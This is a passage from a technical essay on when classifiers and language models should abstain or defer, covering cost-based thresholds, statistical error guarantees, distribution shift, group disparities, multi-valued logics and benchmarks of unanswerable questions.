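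But cases that are hard for the machine may also be hard for people. Suppose reviewers get 20% of those 400 cases wrong and 1% of the rest.

| Arrangement | Cases reviewed | Cost if reviewers err on 5% of all cases | Cost if they err on 20% of the 400 doubtful cases and 1% of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 0 | 1,220 | 1,220 |
| Defer below 0.70 | 150 | 845 | 1,070 |
| Defer below 0.85 | 400 | 720 | 1,320 |
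| Full review | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,860 |

With the less accurate reviewers, deferring below 0.85 costs more than full automation. The right threshold is now 1 − 0.20 − 0.1 = 0.70. The machine should answer the 250 cases at 0.80 itself, because its 20% error rate on them matches the reviewers' and this avoids the review fee.

A designer can easily get the threshold wrong by using the reviewers' average error rate. These reviewers err on 8.6% of all 1,000 cases, which would give a threshold of 0.81. The machine would then defer the 250 cases with a confidence of 0.80, for a total cost of 1,320. The correct input is the reviewers' error rate on the kind of case the machine would pass to them, which can be measured only by testing them on such cases.

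On a yes-or-no question, the machine's more probable answer has at most a 50% chance of being wrong. If the reviewer's error rate plus the relative fee *h*/*L* exceeds 50%, the machine should answer every question rather than defer, even when both answers are equally likely.

### How exact the confidence must be

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which are impossible to know in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that a single threshold does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probability estimates are inaccurate. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which can correct for a system that is overconfident about one class and underconfident about another.

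The rule tolerates many errors in the estimates, because an estimate only has to fall on the same side of the threshold as the true probability. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, where the threshold is 0.8 and the decision is the same whether the true probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96.

Suppose the threshold in the example is 0.85 and the answers with a confidence of 0.98 are right only 94% of the time. The machine makes 36 errors on them instead of 12, but answering is still the right decision because 94% is above the threshold. If the answers with a confidence of 0.80 are right 90% of the time, the machine is wrong to defer them. Deferring those 250 cases costs 375 with the more accurate reviewers, while answering them would have cost 250.

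### Errors at each level of coverage

Researchers plot the selective error at each threshold against the coverage, the share of cases answered. The resulting *risk–coverage curve* has three points in the example.

| Threshold | Coverage | Selective error | Error rate on the cases just added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 60% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 0.70 | 85% | 7.3% | 20% |
| None | 100% | 12.2% | 40% |

If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the curve would be flat at 12.2%. If confidence separated right from wrong answers perfectly, the system could answer 87.8% of cases without an error. Researchers often summarise a curve by the area under it, and a smaller area is better.

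The last column is the one to use for choosing a threshold. A selective error of 7.3% may look acceptable because it averages 600 easy cases with 250 on which the machine is wrong a fifth of the time. Those 250 cases are worth answering only if reviewing them would cost more than the machine's errors on them.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) splits the gap between a real curve and the ideal one into five parts: noise in the data, the limits of the model, confidence that ranks cases in the wrong order, small samples, and slack in deployment. Each part needs a different remedy.

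Even an ideal ranking can't meet every target. If a system errs on a share μ of all cases, and its designer wants a selective error of at most α, the best it can do is to withhold only wrong answers. After it has withheld a share *a* of the cases, its selective error is (μ − *a*)/(1 − *a*). This is no greater than α only if

*a* ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, recommends calculating this minimum before trying any method of abstention. In the example, a 5% target requires withholding at least 7.6% of cases, but the three confidence levels are so coarse that a threshold has to withhold 40%. Kotte also tested five open models on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google. The models were wrong 80% of the time on average, so they would have to leave at least 78% of the questions unanswered to reach a selective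 error of 10%.

### Two thresholds and three zones

For a yes-or-no question, a designer can apply Chow's rule to the probability of "yes" instead of the confidence in the preferred answer, which gives the rule two thresholds. If leaving a case undecided counts as 0.2 times as bad as an error, the system answers "yes" above 0.8 and "no" below 0.2, and leaves the cases in between undecided.

The zones don't have to be symmetrical. Suppose the penalty is 1 for leaving a case undecided, 5 for wrongly telling a healthy patient that they are ill, and 50 for missing an illness. At a probability *p* of illness, the average penalty is 5 × (1 − *p*) for "yes" and 50 × *p* for "no". The penalty for "yes" is lower than for "undecided" if *p* is above 0.80, and the penalty for "no" is lower only if *p* is below 0.02. A patient with a 5% chance of illness therefore falls in the undecided zone, even though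 "no" is 95% likely to be right.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues show that a system can decide when to abstain without estimating a probability. They train one classifier that is penalized heavily for a wrong "yes" and another that is penalized heavily for a wrong "no". If even the first outputs "yes", the system answers "yes", and if even the second outputs "no", it answers "no". Otherwise, the two classifiers disagree and the system abstains.

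### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Many designers can't quantify how bad an error is but can name a maximum error rate. They could try several confidence thresholds on a calibration set and pick one that keeps the error rate below that maximum. But the calibration set may happen to be easy, in which case the error rate will be higher in use than it was on the calibration set.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) allow for this kind of luck. For each candidate threshold, they count the answered questions, *n*, and the errors among them, and calculate an upper limit for the true error rate. They then choose the threshold that lets the model answer the most questions while keeping the upper limit below the target α.

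They use two formulas for the limit. *Hoeffding's* formula adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2*n*)) to the observed error rate, where δ is the accepted chance that the limit is too low. The *Clopper–Pearson* limit is the highest true error rate at which the observed number of errors, or fewer, would still occur with probability δ. It is usually lower than Hoeffding's limit when errors are rare. The table applies both formulas to the 1,000 cases in the example, with δ at 5%.

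| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Observed error | Hoeffding limit | Clopper–Pearson limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 600 | 12 | 2.0% | 7.0% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 850 | 62 | 7.3% | 11.5% | 8.9% |
| None | 1,000 | 122 | 12.2% | 16.1% | 14.0% |

For a target of 10%, Hoeffding's limit allows only the 0.85 threshold, while Clopper–Pearson also allows 0.70. For a target of 5%, Hoeffding's limit allows no threshold at all.

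Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that one with too high an error rate will pass by chance. Dong and Shinnou therefore fix *K* candidate thresholds in advance and test each with a failure probability of δ/*K*. Their theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the method either finds no threshold or finds one whose true selective error is at most α.

Their practical algorithm is less strict. It tests every score in the calibration set as a threshold at the full δ, on the grounds that testing thresholds in a fixed order requires no correction. That is true only if testing stops at the first failure, and the published algorithm continues, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it.

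Dong and Shinnou tested seven open models, measuring uncertainty by semantic entropy (how widely repeated answers differ in meaning). They split the questions in half at random 100 times, setting the threshold on one half and measuring errors on the other. On TriviaQA, with a 10% target and the Clopper–Pearson limit, average selective error was between 8.6% and 9.2% for every model. Coverage ranged from 52% to nearly 100%, and the model with the highest coverage was wrong only 8.8% of the time when it answered every question. With a 5% target, six of the seven models had no usable threshold under Hoeffding's limit in any of the 100 splits.

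For Vicuna-13B, one of the weaker models, the Clopper–Pearson method found a threshold for the 5% target in only 14 of the 100 splits of CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. The average selective error in those 14 was 5.5%, above the target. This is compatible with the theorem's guarantee, because finding no threshold counts as a success. But a designer who deploys the system only when the method finds a threshold may have much less protection than 1 − δ suggests.

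The guarantee also depends on how the researchers define an error. For TriviaQA, they counted an answer as right if it scored at least 0.6 on an automatic measure of similarity to the reference answer. Any wrong answers that pass this test don't count towards the 10%.

### Which cases the guarantee averages over

Dong and Shinnou's guarantee applies to the average over all the questions the system will answer, not to each question or topic. In the example, a threshold of 0.70 meets the 10% error target even though the system is wrong on 20% of the 250 cases with a confidence of 0.80.

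*Conformal* methods also set thresholds on a calibration set, but many of them give a different guarantee. The original kind, conformal prediction, gives a list of possible answers for each question and guarantees that at least 90% of the lists (or another chosen share) contain the right one. The guarantee doesn't cover single-entry lists separately, so a system that answers only when the list has one entry can be wrong more than 10% of the time. Suppose half the questions get a single answer, which is right 80% of the time, and the other half get longer lists that always contain the right answer. Then 90% of all the lists contain the right answer, but 20% of the single answers are wrong.

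*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) adapts these methods to abstention. The basic version picks the least strict threshold at which (errors + 1)/(*n* + 1) is no more than the target α, where *n* is the number of calibration questions, including those the model doesn't answer. This limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, so a system that answers 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong would meet a 5% target, though half its answers are wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that selective error, the share of given answers that are wrong, is more useful because users can see whether the system has answered. The method in that paper averaged 75% correct answers across six datasets, so a system with a guarantee can still be wrong a quarter of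 the time.

The basic version of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' method also guarantees its target only on average, across all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. The designer has only one set, which may be unrepresentative. The researchers calculate that, for a single set, a 5% target implies only a 90% chance that the true rate is below 50%. That is almost no protection, so they also develop versions whose guarantee holds with high probability for the designer's own set.

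### When the data change

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration set. Formally, the calibration and new cases must be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. A hospital may break this condition if it sets its threshold using last year's patients and then installs a new scanner.

Suppose that after such a change, the answers at 0.98 confidence in the example are right only 90% of the time. With a threshold of 0.85, the system still answers 60% of cases, so nobody could tell from the abstention rate that its selective error has risen from 2% to 10%.

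Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another in 16 combinations where the model's overall error rate exceeded the target. In 14 of them, the error rate on the questions the model chose to answer also exceeded the target. Adjusting the threshold after each answer, based on whether it was right, did no better at any of the seven step sizes tested, but it helped when the data changed gradually, reducing the share of violations from 60% to 4%. A monitor given the right answer to every question certified none of the 16 combinations. It avoids false assurance but requires someone to keep checking answers after deployment.

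In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested two small language models that choose from a list of options. They set thresholds for a 10% target on familiar tasks and on two substitutes for unfamiliar ones. They then created nine test conditions by changing the subject, the frequency of the right options or the wording of the list. They trained each model three times, which made 27 tests per model.

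| How the system decides whether to answer | Smaller model: tests above 10% error | Larger model: tests above 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the best option, with a certified threshold | 15 of 27 | 5 of 27 |
| Conformal list with a single entry | 14 of 27 | 9 of 27 |
| Learned uncertainty score, with a certified threshold | 5 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

The learned score also uses the number of options and the gap between the best two. Saeed and colleagues suggest it does better for this reason, since a probability of 60% means something different with four options than with 77. Violations fell to three and two when they always used the stricter of two thresholds, one certified on familiar tasks and the other on the substitutes. They noticed this only after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

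Abstention failed most clearly when the model's confidence no longer tracked its errors. The smaller model was tested on two unfamiliar tasks, sorting bank customers' messages and sorting financial news. Even in the 5% of decisions it was most confident about, it was wrong 30% to 60% of the time, so no useful threshold could have met the target. In a separate test, Saeed and colleagues removed the right option from the list, so every answer was wrong. Their full system abstained on only about 40% of these questions. They say that no guarantee is possible for changes that the calibration data don't represent.

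### Unequal effects across groups

An average error rate can also hide large differences between groups of people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) examines this in five datasets of photos, X-rays and text. "Selective classification" means answering only above a confidence threshold. In each dataset, models tend to learn a shortcut that fails for some group. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients with fluid but no tube, the ones who may still need treatment.

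On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the system abstained more. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy in the lowest-accuracy group rose from 65% to 75% when the system answered only half the cases. Accuracy in the next-lowest group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them widened from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour in photos, accuracy in the lowest-accuracy group fell as the system abstained more. On the other three datasets, that group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

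To explain this, Jones and colleagues give each case a *margin*, which is the system's confidence if its answer is right and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong, with zero confidence meaning a pure guess. A threshold removes the cases with margins near zero and keeps those at both ends. Accuracy then rises in a group where most answers are right, because the positive end is larger, and falls in a group where most are wrong, because the negative end is larger.

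In an invented example, two groups have margins that each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In the group with an average margin of 1, a threshold of 1 raises accuracy from 84% to 96%. In the group with an average of −0.25, the same threshold lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%. Jones and colleagues prove that accuracy moves in these directions for a broad family of symmetric distributions.

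They also compared each system with a benchmark that gave the same number of right and wrong answers but spread its abstentions across groups at random. The real systems did worse than the benchmark on the worst-performing group, so the gap widens partly because of which cases the systems answer.

A system can meet a guarantee and still serve one group badly. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 cases in the example come from a minority, and the machine would get 44 of those 200 wrong if it answered them all.

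| With a threshold of 0.85 | Cases | Answered | Wrong among the answered | Selective error | Error rate without abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 800 | 550 | 3 | 0.5% | 9.8% |
| Minority | 200 | 50 | 9 | 18% | 22% |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 12 | 2% | 12.2% |

Answers given with a confidence of 0.98 are right 98% of the time overall, but only 82% of the time for the minority. The machine leaves three quarters of the minority's cases undecided, compared with 31% of the majority's. If undecided cases wait longer, the minority also bears more of the delay.

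Later work found similar patterns. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) reports that abstaining on uncertain cases made predictions of people's income more accurate, but false negative rates still differed between groups by up to 40 percentage points, with the largest gap between white men and Black women. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) attributes such effects to uncertainty being concentrated in under-represented groups, for which a model has less training data.

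Abstention doesn't always affect groups differently. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested systems that predict whether pupils will answer a question correctly. When the systems abstained on 20% of cases overall, the rate was between 19% and 22% for every gender category. The rate varied more with age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones. These figures don't measure how often the answers given were wrong.

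Abstention can also make fairness easier to achieve. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Schreuder and Chzhen that a classifier forced to decide every case can't always satisfy certain fairness criteria, such as equal error rates across groups. The paper adds that most methods check only broad groups and can miss differences between subgroups within them.

Jones and colleagues' remedy is to improve the model before adding a threshold. They used *group DRO*, a training method that minimises the error of whichever group has the highest error. The resulting models had similar accuracy across groups, and when these models abstained more often, accuracy in the worst group improved on all five datasets. Small gaps remained on two of them. The method requires training data that records each person's group, which developers often don't have.

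Another option is to set a separate threshold for each group. This requires knowing each person's group when the system is in use and having enough calibration cases for every group. In the example, the system answers only 50 of the minority's cases at the 0.85 threshold. Even if it got all 50 right, the Clopper–Pearson limit would be 5.8%, too high to certify a 5% error rate for that group.

Separate figures for each group would also help expose deliberate misuse of undecided states. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* warns of "strategic abstention", in which an institution cites uncertainty to justify deferring people it would rather not serve.

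## How many kinds of "undecided" are useful

A confidence threshold puts all undecided cases into one group, though they may share nothing except low confidence. The machine may have found no evidence on a question, or strong evidence on both sides. The user may have left out a fact, or asked about something nobody knows. Naming each kind separately is useful only if the machine can distinguish the kinds and doing so leads to a better next step.

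### A third truth value

In 1952 the logician Stephen Kleene described a logic with three values: true, false and unknown. If a statement *p* is unknown, so is "not *p*". The table gives the other combinations that involve an unknown. Combinations without an unknown follow ordinary logic.

| *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* | *p* or *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | unknown | unknown | true |
| false | unknown | false | unknown |
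| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

A system can sometimes reach a definite conclusion even when information is missing. If either of two allergies rules out a drug and the patient has one of them, nobody needs to test for the other.

But the tables use only the truth values of a statement's parts, not their content. If *p* is unknown, "not *p*" is unknown too, so the last row makes "*p* or not *p*" unknown. In probability theory, "*p* or not *p*" is certain, because the probabilities of *p* and "not *p*" always add up to 1. Suppose a patient should stay in hospital overnight if an infection is bacterial, and also if it isn't. The patient should stay either way, but a program that applies Kleene's tables gets "unknown" and may order a test that can't change the decision.

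The third value also doesn't record how likely a statement is. If ten patients each have an independent 50% chance of carrying an infection, the chance that at least one carries it is 99.9%. In Kleene's logic, "at least one patient carries it" is just unknown.

A program can handle "*p* or not *p*" correctly by trying every combination of "true" and "false" for the unknowns and checking whether the conclusion ever changes. With ten unknowns this takes about a thousand checks, and with thirty about a billion. A diagnosis may depend on many symptoms joined by "and", "or" and "not", and Kreinovich and colleagues argue that working out exactly what such a formula implies is *NP-hard* once some inputs can be unknown. No known method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. If all the inputs are unknown, a program can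 declare the formula false only after showing that no combination of inputs makes it true, which is a famously hard problem.

The warning isn't a reason to use a single confidence number instead, because calculating the exact probability of such a formula is at least as hard. It also doesn't apply to a system that answers one question at a time.

### NULL in databases

SQL, the standard language for querying databases, has had a third truth value since its first standard in 1986. An empty field contains NULL, and comparing anything with NULL gives "unknown". SQL combines "unknown" with other truth values according to Kleene's tables.

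Suppose a clinic wants a list of patients who have had no positive test:

`SELECT name FROM patients WHERE id NOT IN (SELECT patient_id FROM positive_tests)`

If a single record of a positive test lacks its patient number, this query returns nobody. For example, if the patient numbers on the positive tests are 3, 7 and NULL, SQL checks whether 12 differs from each of them and gets "true and true and unknown", which is unknown. The query lists only patients for whom the condition is true, so it leaves out patient 12 and everyone else, and it looks to the clinic as if every patient has tested positive.

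The logic is defensible, because the unidentified test might belong to patient 12. But the query can only list a patient or not, so "unknown" has the same effect as "false". In other parts of SQL, "unknown" has the same effect as "true". For example, a rule that a dose must not exceed 100 milligrams accepts a record with no dose, because such rules reject only what is definitely false. An undecided state is just as easy to lose if the next program accepts only "yes" or "no".

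NULL also doesn't record why a value is missing. The clinic may not have done the test, may have lost the result, or may have had no reason to test that patient. Edgar Codd, who devised the relational model behind SQL databases, proposed in 1990 to distinguish missing values from inapplicable ones, which required a fourth truth value. SQL never adopted this. Programmers who need the reason often store it in a separate column, which keeps the logic simple.

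### Ignorance and conflict

In 1977 the logician Nuel Belnap considered a computer that receives reports from several sources, which may contradict each other. For each statement, the computer records separately whether any source has reported it true and whether any has reported it false, so the statement can have one of four values: true only, false only, both, or neither.

| | No report that *p* is false | A report that *p* is false |
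|---|---|---|
| No report that *p* is true | neither | false |
| A report that *p* is true | true | both |

"Neither" stands for ignorance and "both" for conflict. When the computer combines two statements with "and", it counts the result as reported true if both parts were reported true, and as reported false if at least one part was reported false.

| and | true | false | neither | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
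| true | true | false | neither | both |
| false | false | false | false | false |
| neither | neither | false | neither | false |
| both | both | false | false | both |

Joining a "neither" statement and a "both" statement with "and" surprisingly gives "false". The "both" statement has a report against it, which counts against the whole, and the "neither" statement has no report in its favour.

The fourth value keeps contradictions from spreading. In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so two conflicting entries about one drug would let a program derive any claim about any other drug. In Belnap's logic, the conflict affects only conclusions that depend on those entries.

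Belnap's computer doesn't weigh its reports, though. Given the single weak argument in Kreinovich and colleagues' thought experiment, it returns "true", the answer they object to. To get "undecided" instead, a designer has to measure how strong the evidence is and decide how much is enough. Measuring the evidence for and the evidence against separately is enough to place a case in any of the four categories. The separate indeterminacy score that Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache propose is therefore useful only if it adds information that the truth and falsity scores don't contain.

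### Testing the modified softmax

Kreinovich and colleagues' stopgap reads the strength of the evidence from the logits, the network's raw scores. They add a constant *C* to the denominator of softmax, so the share for "yes" becomes

exp(*x*₊) / (exp(*x*₊) + exp(*x*₋) + *C*),

and "don't know" gets the remaining share, *C* divided by the same sum. (They also allow for a scaling factor, here set to 1.) The table shows what happens with *C* = 1.

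| Logits for "yes" and "no" | Ordinary softmax | "Don't know" in the modified softmax |
|---|---|---|
| −2.8 and −3 | 55% and 45% | 90% |
| 0.2 and 0 | 55% and 45% | 31% |
| 5 and 5 | 50% and 50% | 0.3% |
| 10.2 and 10 | 55% and 45% | 0.002% |

If logits measure evidence, the formula separates ignorance from conflict. It gives "don't know" a probability of 31% when the evidence is weak (logits of 0.2 and 0) and close to 0% when the evidence is strong on both sides (logits of 5 and 5).

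The system may still answer when it shouldn't. At 0.2 and 0, "yes" gets 38%, so a system that outputs the answer with the largest share says "yes". "Don't know" wins only if *C* is above 1.22. At 5 and 5, "yes" and "no" get just under 50% each, and the system also needs a confidence threshold to avoid picking one arbitrarily. Kreinovich and colleagues recommend choosing *C* to match users' own estimates, but no single *C* resolves conflict.

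A more basic difficulty is that ordinary training doesn't determine how large the logits are, because softmax uses only the difference between them. A network could add 10 to both logits on every question without changing its training loss, but if the logits started at 0.2 and 0, the share of "don't know" would fall from 31% to 0.002%.

Forcing the two logits to average zero would fix their level, but the share of "don't know" would then depend only on the gap between them, as ordinary confidence does. The new state would add nothing, because a threshold on that share would pick out the same cases as a threshold on confidence.

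In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) defend the idea that logits measure evidence. They want to distinguish a language model that doesn't know an answer from one that knows several. When they asked Llama 2 to name a president, the most likely name got a probability of only 38%, because many names would have been correct. Knowing several correct answers is a third possibility besides ignorance and conflict, and ordinary probabilities don't distinguish it from either.

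The usual training loss doesn't constrain the level of the logits, because it stays the same when every logit rises by the same amount. Ma and colleagues argue that it does constrain the level, since it can be rewritten as a loss based on evidence plus a term that limits the logits, but under such a rise any increase in one term cancels a decrease in the other. The level may still carry information as a by-product of how networks process familiar text, and Ma and colleagues report good results with it, but designers would have to check this for each model.

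Training with the modified softmax would determine the overall level of the logits, since adding 10 to both would then change the loss. But it would also push "don't know" towards zero, because every training example has "yes" or "no" as its right answer and any probability given to "don't know" raises the loss. If 55% of a group of similar cases are "yes", the lowest loss comes from answering 55% "yes", 45% "no" and 0% "don't know". Training therefore needs to include examples for which "don't know" is the right answer, or use a score that gives it some credit. Kreinovich and colleagues' ideal of training on the value of each answer would provide such a score.

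### Keeping the two sources of doubt apart

In *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers*, Sulc (2026) trained an image classifier that uses a similar formula. Each of three parts of the network, called heads, computes evidence for every class, and a constant in the denominator leaves a share for ignorance. Sulc combines the heads' outputs with a rule that Ronald Yager proposed in 1987. Where two heads support incompatible answers, the rule moves the conflicting share to "undecided".

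An invented example with two heads illustrates why one number for "undecided" isn't enough.

| | Both heads know little | The heads disagree |
|---|---|---|
| First head: yes, no, unknown | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.8, 0, 0.2 |
| Second head: yes, no, unknown | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0, 0.8, 0.2 |
| Combined: yes, no, undecided | 0.17, 0.17, 0.66 | 0.16, 0.16, 0.68 |
| Undecided because of ignorance | 0.64 | 0.04 |
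| Undecided because of conflict | 0.02 | 0.64 |

The combined results are almost identical, but for opposite reasons. The rule calculates ignorance and conflict separately before adding them, so a designer can keep both numbers.

Sulc compared the network's undecided share with disagreement among people, using 10,000 images, each labelled by about 50 people. The share rose from 0.8% for the images people agreed on most to 4.3% for those they agreed on least. The network had trained only on single correct labels, so it had not learned this pattern from people's disagreements. But ordinary measures can do as well. On pairs of sentences that 100 people had judged, the undecided share's correlation with human disagreement was 0.35, compared with 0.39 for the entropy of ordinary softmax probabilities.

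A 4% share is also too small to make "undecided" the most likely output on a typical contested image. This is to be expected, because training rewarded confidence in the correct label and slightly penalised ignorance.

Sulc's network provides some evidence that the level of the logits can become informative when the loss depends on it. Sulc tested a measure called *energy*, which uses the same sum of exponentials as the modified softmax and so ranks cases in the same order. Energy separated familiar from unfamiliar kinds of image with an AUROC of 86%, compared with 65% for the highest softmax probability from the same logits.

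### A language model as a four-valued judge

A designer can also ask a language model for the evidence on each side. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, ask a model in one prompt whether it can verify a claim and in another whether it can refute it. The two replies together determine one of Belnap's four values, which a conventional logic program uses in its reasoning. The method also has an "undefined" value for replies that ignore the instructions, but it never occurred in 14,400 evaluations.

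The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 800 answers to factual and scientific questions, half of them wrong. The four-valued judge called an answer true if it could verify it and not refute it, false if it could refute it and not verify it, and undecided if it could do both or neither. The verdicts were scored with *F1*, which combines the share of true (or false) answers that the judge labels correctly with the share of its "true" (or "false") labels that are correct. Averaged over the two labels, F1 was about 0.06 higher than when the models simply judged each answer true or false. But the four-valued judge reached a verdict on only 54% of the answers, and it took about twice as much time and text.

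For the three larger models, F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.70 on the scientific questions and from 0.66 to 0.74 on the factual ones. If F1 is roughly the share of correct verdicts, the simple method would have been right on only about 54% of the answers that the four-valued judge withheld. This is little better than chance, so the judge seems to have withheld suitable cases. But Allen and colleagues didn't compare it with a single confidence threshold that withheld the same number of answers, so the improvement may not have come from using four values.

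The distinction between "both" and "neither" looks less reliable. On the factual questions, with one of the prompts, the GPT models labeled 59% of answers "both" and about 0.1% "neither", while the Claude models labeled 20% "both" and 30% "neither". The questions were the same, so the labels probably depend heavily on how readily each model marks something as verified or refuted.

Allen and colleagues' examples also support this. GPT-4o could neither verify nor refute that aspirin is safe for the heart, so the result was "neither". Yet they explain that low doses protect some patients' hearts and put others at risk of bleeding, which is closer to conflict than to ignorance. A system that responded to "neither" by searching for more evidence would find plenty and still be unable to settle the claim.

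The method did better at catching plain mistakes. Allen and colleagues built a database about medicines with deliberately false rules, such as "all benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) are non-addictive". The logic program derived 712 conclusions, and GPT-4o checked them. The system found 92 contradictions, including one for each of the 25 opioids that the database implied were non-addictive, and the four-valued logic kept these contradictions from affecting unrelated conclusions.

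Conflict is easier to locate when it is between documents. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) uses a separate model to measure the evidence in each retrieved passage, and treats a low total as ignorance. If two treatment guidelines disagree, a system built this way could show the reader both.

### Naming states by the next step

A designer could have each "undecided" answer name the next step (look it up, ask the user, wait, consult a person, or say that no answer exists) instead of the source of the doubt. Many different doubts call for the same step. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes six reasons for not answering a question. In the table, the question about the dog comes from that paper, and the other examples and the next steps are illustrations.

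| Reason | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | How much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with no weight stated | Ask the user |
| Unclear intention | Who won the election, with no place or year | Ask the user |
| Outdated knowledge | Today's exchange rate | Look it up |
| Unknown answer | Whether there is life on Jupiter's moon Europa | Say that nobody knows yet |
| False premise | Why the Moon produces its own light | Correct the premise |
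| Subjective question | Which of two cities is more beautiful | Explain that it depends on taste |

Missing context and unclear intention can share one "undecided" state. The list also leaves out the common case where the question has an answer but this particular model can't determine it. The system could then look up the answer or consult a person.

An extra undecided state is worthwhile only if the system assigns cases to it accurately enough. Suppose 80% of undecided questions need a search and 20% need a detail from the user, and all wasted steps are equally bad. A system with one undecided state can always search first and ask only if that fails, wasting a step in 20% of cases. A system with separate states for searching and asking does better only if it chooses correctly more than 80% of the time.

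However, wasted steps are rarely equally bad. A needless search takes seconds, while a needless question annoys the user. The worst mistake may be to say wrongly that no answer exists, because the user then has no reason to look further. A system should therefore require the strongest evidence before reporting that no answer exists.

One objection to naming states by the next step is that the step depends on what the system has access to. A model without internet access has to refer questions to a person that it could otherwise look up. If developers have trained a model to output "consult a person" for such questions, they may have to retrain it when they add a search tool. The name also leaves out the reason for the doubt. A pharmacist who receives a case marked "consult a person" doesn't know what to check, but would know where to start if it were marked "two guidelines disagree on the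 dose".

These objections don't justify a long list of states. The model can output a written explanation with each state, much as a doubtful thyroid result comes with an estimated risk of cancer, and the surrounding software can choose the next step from the available tools. The system then needs only as many states as there are different next steps.

### How well models recognise unanswerable questions

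Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. Models often abstained on questions whose answers nobody knows, and on one set they were nearly perfect. They did worse when a question lacked information, rested on a false premise or asked for an opinion. On MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing details about the patient, some models almost never abstained.

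Model size had almost no effect on abstention across versions of Llama from 8 to 405 billion parameters. Two models trained to reason before answering abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and they often invented the missing detail. A prompt that described when not to answer helped, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it makes models any better at reasoning about uncertainty.

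The benchmark measures whether a model abstains, but not whether it does so for the right reason. A model that replies "I don't know" to the question about the dog gets the same credit as one that asks for the dog's weight. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) also notes that the benchmark has only two classes, answerable and unanswerable. Kirichenko and colleagues count a caveat as abstention, so some of the successes may just be hedges.

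An explicit "uncertain" option doesn't always help. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models incomplete information about someone's preferences and asked questions that the information couldn't settle. The models filled the gaps with assumptions, for example by completing a partial ranking in alphabetical order. An "uncertain" option stopped this in some settings but not others.

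Reasoning models often detect that a task is missing information. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found that models needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify the gap, but then kept reasoning. Rewarding them for stopping at that point improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened their reasoning by 44%.

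Tsvilodub and colleagues also gave people 24 questions of the same kinds and analysed answers from 83 participants. People recognised unanswerable questions more often than any of the seven reasoning models did. But the comparison favours people, because they saw examples first and had to choose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable", while the models wrote free answers after a prompt that warned of missing information.

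A system could use the model's reasoning text to trigger an undecided state. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) compiled 102 phrases that express doubt, such as "impossible to determine" and "without the details". Their method stops the model when these phrases appear more often than they do in its reasoning about solvable problems. The system can then ask the user for clarification or abstain. The method doesn't need access to the model's internals or examples of unanswerable questions from the field where the system will be used.

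### Whether models can give the right reason

*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can correctly identify why they are uncertain. The study gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions and told them to answer, report that the question was at fault, or report that they lacked the ability to answer it. If the question is at fault, the model should ask the user about it, and if the model lacks the ability, it should search or use another tool. The study treated the model as at fault whenever it failed a question that has an answer.

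The table shows F1 for each label. The last row is calculated from their formula for a model that blames the question every time.

| Model | Factual: question at fault | Factual: model at fault | Mathematical: question at fault | Mathematical: model at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 67% | 82% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 67% | 83% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 29% | 58% | 71% |
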